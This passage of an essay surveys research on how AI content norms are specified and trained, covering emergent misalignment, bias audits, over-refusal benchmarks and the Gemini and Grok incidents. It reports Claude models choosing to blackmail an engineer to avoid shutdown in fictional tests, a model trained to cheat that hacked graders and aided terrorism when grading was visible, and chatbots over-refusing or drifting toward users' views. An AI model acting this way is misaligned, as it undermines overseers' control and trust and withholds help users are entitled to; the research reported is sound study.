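Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score started at 7% because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o became, although it had much less safety training to lose. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary ones.

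That isn't decisive, because OpenAI had still trained these models to be helpful assistants, which may itself suppress villainous behavior. Vetter and colleagues found signs of both processes. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on only about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment score of 0.5%, even though it is unrelated to code or hatred. Both explanations can account for this, because a little good training might restore the old restraints or bring back the helpful character.

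On either account, the failure is in what training instilled. The examples specified bad code or bad advice clearly enough, but the model learned something much broader. So a developer can't assume that a norm on offence will stay fixed during other training. This supports including content norms in alignment research, though it doesn't show that every content norm poses the same problem as every other goal.

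There are also limits to how far trained behavior spreads. Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated and hacked on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model at refusing to help with terrorism. It did help with terrorism when the researchers told it that the task would be graded and made the grader visible. Training on rude answers in one setting might likewise produce a model that is rude only there, but nobody can assume so in advance, and tests in other settings would miss the rudeness.

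### Examples and reasons

Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as good news because, if bad behaviour can spread from a few examples, perhaps good behaviour can too.

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers tested the idea by adding a small amount of training on six desirable traits, including fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward. But the other traits included truthfulness and accepting correction, so the result doesn't show what training on fairness alone would do. Training a model only to treat groups fairly, then testing it for deception, would be a much better test of whether content norms help with other goals.

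*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about which kinds of training generalise to new situations. It examines why Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats. That had been enough for chatbots, but it didn't prepare the models to act as agents that read email and use tools.

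This is evidence against the idea that training chatbots to follow content norms would also make agents safe. It supports Scott Alexander's doubts about what success in preventing offensive jokes would predict, although he was worried about deliberate deception, while Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure to gaps in the training.

Researchers first tried to reduce misalignment by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In every example, the assistant had an opportunity to misbehave and did not take it. The misalignment rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, fell only from 22% to 15%.

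The researchers then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in every response, but now it tended to explain why. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers also tried a dataset in which users face ethical dilemmas and the assistant only gives advice, so none of the examples show the assistant itself being tempted.

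| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases like the test, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of similar cases with about 1/28 of the text. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader set of automated audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and leaving out that step raised the rate to 19%.

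Kutasov and colleagues found that when a model was trained only on examples of the right actions, the lesson didn't carry over well. The examples were correct, so the problem was in instilling the norms. They also found a problem in specifying the norms. Selecting examples with the model that Anthropic used to score answers in training worked even worse, apparently because that model's scores were a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations.

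None of these tests involved offence, but the results suggest how to train a model on norms about it. A developer could show the model thousands of refusals to tell ethnic jokes, or examples of an assistant explaining why one joke humiliates people and another doesn't. The second approach will probably generalise better, and it requires the developer to have a reason for treating the two jokes differently.

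People can support the same rule for different reasons. One person might think that jokes at the expense of weaker groups do more harm, and another that a chatbot should treat everyone alike. The chatbots tested by Kim and colleagues refused a White speaker's joke about Black people more often than the reverse. A model that learned the first reason would have grounds to do this, but a model that learned the second would not. Teaching a model the reasons for a rule therefore makes the political choice harder to avoid, even though it seems to work best technically.

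### How far the lessons carry

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The first difficulty Lindsey raises is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes it harder to tell whether a model refused a request for a joke because it understood the norm or because it recognised a phrase.

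*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattering users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

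Both findings can be true. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and the agents could improve several scores at once. Giving a model a good character is a vaguer goal. Some content norms, such as never using a particular slur as an insult, are close to the failures they chose. "Don't demean people" is closer to good character, because nobody has a complete test for it.

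Anthropic has also tried teaching a model the contents of its specification before the main alignment training, so that the later training generalises better. The model learns the written norm directly instead of having to infer it from examples. This approach can't help if the written norm is unclear.

These rates describe how models behave in particular tests. As Millière argues, determined users can still get around norms that developers have trained into a model.

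### Harmless requests that look harmful

Training a model to avoid offensive content can also cause over-refusal. The model might refuse to explain a slur to someone who asks what it means, or to give a historian examples of racist propaganda. Peng and colleagues noted that tools which judge text word by word can't reliably recognise when a writer quotes toxic speech to condemn it.

Suppose 1,000 users ask for jokes about ethnic groups and ten of them want something demeaning. A classifier that is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy among those Peng and colleagues tested on generated text, would catch nine of the ten. It would also flag 99 of the 990 harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every flagged request would therefore refuse 11 harmless requests for each demeaning one.

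Better classifiers would help, but some over-refusal follows from the target itself. If a developer thinks that telling a demeaning joke is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the chatbot should refuse whenever the chance that a joke is demeaning exceeds 10%:

9 × p > 1 × (1 − p), so p > 0.1

A chatbot that perfectly follows this rule will refuse a request that has an 85% chance of being harmless. That refusal is what the developer wanted, though critics may call it a training failure. But the chatbot has learned the norm badly if it puts the chance at 15% based only on the word "Polish".

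Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure how often models refuse safe requests. It contains 250 safe requests that models should answer and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Some of the safe requests concern discrimination against invented groups, or absurd discrimination against real ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe requests outright and another 22% in part. That model is now long out of date, but its results showed that a few cautious instructions and some clumsy training could block many harmless requests.

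A larger test, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), has 80,000 requests that seem harmful but aren't. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Developers had mostly made their models safer by making them more cautious overall. The same trade-off appears with requests about drugs, weapons or hacking, but people disagree more often about whether a request is harmless when the concern is offence.

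The opposite error can occur when an AI model judges other models' answers. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a rule by itself and then the same rule as part of a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke OpenAI's rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the larger Model Spec that contains it.

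Judges were almost always more lenient when they read a rule alongside others than when they read it alone, and every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew. Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by training a judge specifically for the task and by making the rules clearer, but asking judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

This is a failure of specification, because the judge's interpretation of the rule determines the training signal. A company could unintentionally loosen its enforcement of a rule about hateful content by adding a rule about medical advice. It could also end up with a chatbot that refuses gentle jokes and a judge that approves cruel ones.

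### Truthfulness and political lean

Content norms can also shift when developers train for something that sounds neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on standard collections of true and false statements. They then used the models to score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

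The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. The gap was especially large on climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Existing reward models, trained on people's general preferences, also favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models did so more strongly.

The experiment can't easily separate two explanations. The left-leaning statements may have been more accurate on some topics, in which case the training partly worked as intended. Or the collections of facts may contain other cues that correlate with left-leaning views, such as the style of a certain kind of writer. That would be a failure of specification, because the model would have learned more than truthfulness from the examples.

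A more recent experiment makes the second explanation easier to believe. Astral Codex Ten reports that some of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model's answers on other topics then began to resemble those of a person from that period. They included the claim that a woman's place is in the home, although the training data contained nothing about women. This shift was conservative, so such side effects don't always favour the left.

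Researchers could test the explanations for the left-leaning reward models by training on the same facts written in different styles, or by using pairs of equally accurate political statements. If the lean remained when the style changed but disappeared when accuracy was equal, truthfulness would seem a much more likely cause than bias.

Even then, the test would work only for statements that are true or false. When people argue about labour unions, they partly disagree about facts, such as what unions do to wages, and partly about how much weight to give workers, employers and customers. Researchers can measure how often a model's answers to the second kind of question agree with the left, but they can't use that measurement to decide how often the answers should agree.

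## What failures and audits of deployed models show

When a released model produces something outrageous, its maker usually says the output was unintended. Critics may reply that what the maker did intend was also objectionable. Better engineering can fix unintended behavior, but it won't satisfy people who object to what the maker intended. The scandals over Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok involved both unintended behavior and objections to the makers' intentions.

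### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people, then switched the feature off about three weeks later. Users had been sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

A senior vice president at Google gave the company's explanation: Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. It goes roughly like this:

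1. Gemini has users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may want to see people of more than one ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range.
2. A user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.
3. The tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range, so Gemini varied the ethnicity of people in historical scenes too.
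4. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

The inaccurate historical pictures look like a failure of specification, because Google wanted them to be an exception to its norm of showing a range of people, and its tuning didn't provide for that. Gemini also over-refused. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any group or to produce inaccurate historical ones. But he didn't withdraw the norm or say what the range should be. Pictures of "a doctor" could still show groups equally, or in proportion to the country's workforce or population.

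Some critics objected to the norm itself. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024). Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* describes a split between people who blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture and people who saw a flawed but good-faith attempt. The US government's order against "woke AI" later cited the case.

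If Google had fixed both faults before the launch, Gemini would have drawn historically plausible soldiers and white veterinarians on request. It would still have varied the ethnicity of doctors when users didn't specify it. That would have satisfied people who complained only about false history, but people who think Google shouldn't adjust ethnicity at all would still have objected, though probably to a much smaller audience.

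Fixing the faults would also have required more decisions about the norm. A request for Nazis doesn't call for diversity, but the right response to "a surgeon in the 1950s" or "a medieval king" is less obvious when the user doesn't name a country. Someone has to decide which requests "clearly" call for accuracy, and each decision changes the target a little.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. In 2025 its behaviour changed several times because somebody had edited its system prompt. Musk wanted some of these edits but not others.

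On 14 May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes its reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated", added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined", and didn't mention baseball.

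xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as Newsday (2025) reported. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

If xAI's account is right, the May incident was mainly a failure to control who could decide how Grok should behave. Grok followed the employee's instruction, though presumably in many more conversations than the employee intended. Making Grok better at following instructions wouldn't have solved this, and might have made the change harder to notice. A similar incident happened in February, when Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An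 xAI engineer blamed that on an employee too.

Musk made other changes openly. WUSF (2025) recounts that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns. He had deliberately changed what Grok was meant to say, and on this question the change worked.

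The New York Times measured the wider effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different prompts that xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political* reports that in May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In July, after Musk had complained about an answer on this subject, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant.

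The prompts gave only crude control over Grok's answers, though. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk wanted Grok to agree with him, but while its answers moved closer to his views on taxes, they possibly moved further from them on abortion.

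On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. Many people blamed an instruction in a prompt that xAI had published a few days earlier, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased.

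xAI blamed something else. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. By removing lines and testing the results, its staff identified three that caused the trouble. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its other values, and repeat whatever hatred was already in the thread.

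The timing fits this explanation fairly well. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, the day the Hitler posts appeared. The published instruction had been in place since at least 6 July. xAI removed it after the scandal but restored it on 15 July, which suggests that the company didn't think it was the main cause. The instruction could still have made the old lines more dangerous. Outsiders couldn't check because, as the programmer Willison noticed, the prompt history xAI had published doesn't include the line about offending people.

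Nobody at xAI has said they wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and there is no reason to think they did. But someone at the company once wrote that Grok shouldn't be afraid to offend people, which is a contested content norm. Grok's posts were therefore an unintended result of a choice that many people would have disliked even if it had worked as intended.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

Companies and journalists have also tried to measure whether chatbots favour one side in politics. Most companies say they want neutral models, but whether a model that leans to one side fails to meet that goal depends on what "neutral" means, and the best-known tests define it differently.

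OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and the answer should stay objective whichever version the user asks. A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
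- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when several are legitimate;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models' answers more biased than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

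For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a political topic from opposite sides, such as a request to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican one. A model is "even-handed" if it helps equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

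GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, and Claude did not come first in its own grading, which should ease some of the suspicion about Anthropic using its own model to grade competitors. A bigger concern than the choice of grader may be that Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Anthropic says these prompts can make an appreciable difference. The company reported similar scores for newer models in April 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*.

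The Washington Post published the most widely discussed independent test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Schaul asked the models behind six chatbots more than two dozen questions (the published percentages imply 30) and required answers of no more than 30 words. Schaul then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

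The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's model in 70% and Claude in 43%, while Gemini gave both sides in 93%. GPT-5.5's answers favoured abolishing the electoral college and introducing single-payer health care. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", also gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

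| Test | What a neutral model does | What it can do and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stays objective however slanted the question is | Give one side when the grader sees no other legitimate view |
| Anthropic | Helps equally well with opposing requests | Take one side when a user asks an open question |
| The Washington Post | Includes arguments from both sides in its answer | Recommend the same side every time |

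A model might write an excellent essay for or against the electoral college, but answer yes and explain why when asked whether to abolish it in a reply limited to 30 words. It would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. Another model might mention both sides in every short answer, but write three careful paragraphs when a user wants a liberal essay and a few bullet points when a user wants a conservative one. That model would do badly on Anthropic's test and well on the Post's.

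### Changing the score without changing the model

Different definitions of bias don't fully explain why OpenAI's models looked good to OpenAI and bad to the Post. OpenAI also counts one-sided coverage as bias, so it should have objected to many of the answers Schaul recorded. The company said it couldn't reproduce them.

A post on LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, suggests that the instructions were largely responsible. Its author repeated the Post's test on two of the models and then relaxed the conditions one at a time:

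| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Even the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to make a difference, though the difference was within the margin of error. Perhaps the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side.

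The last row of the table is less convincing than the others because it leaves out some of the questions. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, an idea most Republicans also reject. That seems reasonable, but a cutoff of 10% or 40% would have given the same model a different score.

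Two other models then graded the remaining answers more strictly. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 81% included arguments from both sides, but 73% showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. The same GPT-5.5 answers can therefore look balanced or left-leaning, depending on whether you check which arguments appear or which ones the answer favors.

Including both sides isn't always an improvement, either. Gemini, the most neutral model by the Post's measure, was the only one to offer an argument for conquering territory. Some people will find this balanced and others absurd. According to the LessWrong post, evidence on subjects such as tariffs and climate change can lead a model to positions that Americans now associate with the left. A company then has to choose between balance and a straight answer. Ceren Budak, a researcher whom Schaul interviewed, said that neutrality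 is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups.

Gemini did much worse in long conversations. Vetto, a company that evaluates models, simulated users who argued with a chatbot for 26 to 30 messages and checked the conversations against 11 criteria for neutrality. Grok 4.3 met Vetto's standard in 72% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 57%, GPT-5.5 in 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%. The models' main fault was drifting towards the user's opinion under pressure, which nobody can detect in a 30-word answer.

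Results for Grok are especially inconsistent. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Andrew Hall, a co-author of the study that supplied the Post's questions, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans shown answers from 2025 models judged Grok the most left-wing. If Musk wanted a model that the public regards as conservative, he had evidently not achieved that by then.

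### Who is asking, and where

Tests with fixed questions also rely on a model treating everyone alike. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested this assumption in 7,500 conversations with six systems. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

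On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with whoever was asking, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok accommodated conservatives but not liberals. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't simply agree with them. On climate change and Nazism, most systems gave every user the same answer. All six agreed with the user about pineapple, so they could adapt their answers to users but did so less on certain topics.

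Timoneda concludes that restraint is a policy, and calls the pattern of answers a "revealed alignment policy". This may overstate how deliberate the companies were. He accepts that such patterns come partly from deliberate rules and partly from training, and that outsiders usually can't tell which. Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing views equally, so it is hard to believe that anyone there decided Claude should answer strongly conservative users more often. That pattern looks like a failure to meet Anthropic's goal, whereas Gemma's refusals could easily be intentional.

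Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A test that averages over all users could miss a change like this. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, a 2026 paper, raises the related concern that a model may adapt its answers to the sort of person it infers is running the test.

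Just before the US midterm elections, Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT through real people's accounts instead of scripted users (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In five states with close Senate races, 160 people let the researchers send questions through their accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on or off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

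CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeated the test a week after the election, asking whom users *should have* voted for. ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. It had also stopped citing the official voting information that appeared in 78% of such answers before the election. OpenAI may have relaxed special precautions, which would be a change of target. Or the past tense may have made the question look like harmless speculation, which would show that the norm against picking candidates was tied too closely to the usual wording.

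The norm also seems to be a feature of the product more than of the model. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races by the research studio Convovo. When Convovo's researchers used the developer interface and demanded a single name, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92% of the time. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined the same request, although simple rewording could get around the refusal. OpenAI pointed out that most people use the consumer version. Its critics can reply that a model's strong preference may still show in conversations where nobody asks for a name.

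The same models can look quite different outside the United States. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The writing tasks differed from those in the American tests, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But the Post's test counts support for public health care as left-wing, while conservatives in many countries support it, so a company that sells one model worldwide can't put it in the political centre everywhere.

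### Methods that serve any target

xAI changed Grok's politics with the same kind of tool that Anthropic uses to make Claude more even-handed, a few sentences in a system prompt. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, think that alignment researchers should worry about this. They describe alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic tools", and go through the stages of building a chatbot to show how someone could misuse each one:

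- Filtering the original training text can remove a historical event from what a model knows. This is expensive, but the effect is hard to undo.
- Training on people's preferences can favour an ideology if the developer picks raters who share it. Training from written principles makes this easier still, because the developer only has to edit the principles.
- System prompts and output filters are cheap and quick to change, though their effects are shallow.

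Their evidence comes mainly from China, whose rules require chatbots to follow "socialist core values", and from Grok. They use the Grok case a little too confidently. They say Musk's company deliberately realigned the chatbot to promote claims of white genocide, whereas xAI blamed an employee acting without authorisation. They also link the praise of Hitler to the "politically incorrect" instruction without discussing the old lines that xAI identified. Musk's promised "fixes" are enough to support their point without either claim.

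Ball and Hackemann count a content norm as misuse only if it violates human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The human rights test clearly covers hiding a massacre. The second test is harder to apply, because a company that secretly makes its chatbot bland to protect its brand also serves private interests without telling users.

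At first, their argument seems to support Christiano's separation of method from policy, since the same training can stop a chatbot from demeaning ethnic groups or from mentioning the Tiananmen Square massacre. On this view, researchers can improve the training method without deciding what a chatbot should be stopped from saying.

Better alignment methods can make political control easier. A government that wanted to control what millions of people read used to need many loyal editors, and could now get some of the same effect from one model that reliably follows its instructions. Alignment research can therefore have political effects even if the researchers never choose the norms a model follows. Those effects depend heavily on who controls the models and how many there are, which is why Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models and outside audits.

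The methods may also suit some political targets better than others. A developer can specify "never discuss this massacre" with a list of phrases and check compliance one answer at a time. Political balance, like inclusion in generated images, has to be judged across many outputs, and auditors disagree about how to measure it. If that difference holds up, current methods work somewhat better for suppressing a subject than for treating it fairly. Ball and Hackemann don't make this argument, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same engineers both tasks.

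Ball and Hackemann still don't think alignment research should stop, because unaligned models can also hurt people, and the danger grows as AI systems act more independently. They consider the objection that a censor could simply ban foreign models, as China has done. Everyone can see a ban, though, while a user who gets a slanted answer may not know that anything is missing. They want companies to disclose how they align their models, at least to independent auditors. Grok shows why such disclosures need checking. xAI promised to publish its prompts, and two months later it blamed Grok's behavior on a line that wasn't among the published ones.

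## Whether people agree on content norms and who may settle them

People who treat content norms as a political matter usually claim that people disagree about the norms and that a company has no standing to settle the disagreement for everyone else. Both claims could be true of some norms and false of others. If nearly everyone accepts a norm, it hardly matters that a company adopted it without asking anyone.

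### How much raters disagree about offence

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive they found 15 short posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and not hostile to anyone, and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

Black and white participants both found the anti-Black posts offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if race made no difference. Women rated these posts as more offensive than men did, by a similar margin.

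Beliefs mattered more than either race or gender:

| Participant's belief or leaning | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as offensive |
|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.51 |
| Thinks hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |

The strongest of these explains about 26% of the variation in ratings (0.51² = 0.26), so most of the variation has other causes. When Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, which is closer to how companies collect such data, beliefs had weaker effects in the same direction.

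People differ in which posts they find offensive, not just in how strict they are. Conservative participants tended to be more lenient about the anti-Black posts but harsher about the ones in African American English. A company therefore can't satisfy everyone by choosing the right level of strictness. If opinions about offence lay on a single scale, majority preferences could not cycle, but this finding makes a single scale less likely.

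A company could recruit a panel of raters perfectly balanced by race and gender and still find that they mostly agree about hate speech. Software can also reflect one side's views without anyone planning it. PerspectiveAPI, a popular tool for detecting toxic text, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot and had 123 Americans judge whether its last reply was unsafe. "Unsafe" covered dangerous advice, misinformation and taking sides in politics, as well as hatred and stereotypes. They removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with three to five in most such projects.

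The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert's verdict on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4%. These in-house experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their standard is probably close to the company's. They may well have noticed harms that other people missed, such as bad medical advice. An expert's advantage over 104 other people is less obvious when judging whether a joke is offensive.

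*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses a larger set of these ratings. Neither race nor gender clearly affected the ratings by itself, but combinations of them did. For example, Asian women reported fewer problems than Asian men, while White women reported more than White men. Some of the groups were very small, so the details may not be reliable.

The researchers excluded 31 raters as unreliable. One warning sign was that a rater disagreed with the others unusually often. The researchers checked each case by hand before excluding anyone, but a routine quality check can easily remove the disagreement a study sets out to measure.

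Some disagreement may also come from missing context. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that good speech means different things in scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative work. When two raters disagree about a joke, one may be picturing a comedian's first draft and the other a customer service chat. If so, telling them the setting might resolve the dispute without a vote on values.

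### What people want from a chatbot

The largest international study of this kind is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models about subjects they chose and rated the replies. The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial topics. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

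Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89. The importance of a chatbot reflecting their own values received an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People therefore disagree about whether a chatbot should share their values, as well as about which values are right.

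In the US sample, most participants would not choose even the most popular model's reply. A participant who saw it beside the replies of three random rivals would choose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

The other 55% did not necessarily have different moral views. People also rated replies higher if they were longer or ended with a question, and lower if the model refused to engage. But Kirk and colleagues found such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so it is mostly unclear why people preferred different models.

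They also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose worse for the population than representative panels did. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that gave the population higher average satisfaction than representative panels' choices did, but were worse for people who weren't white.

### Where people agree

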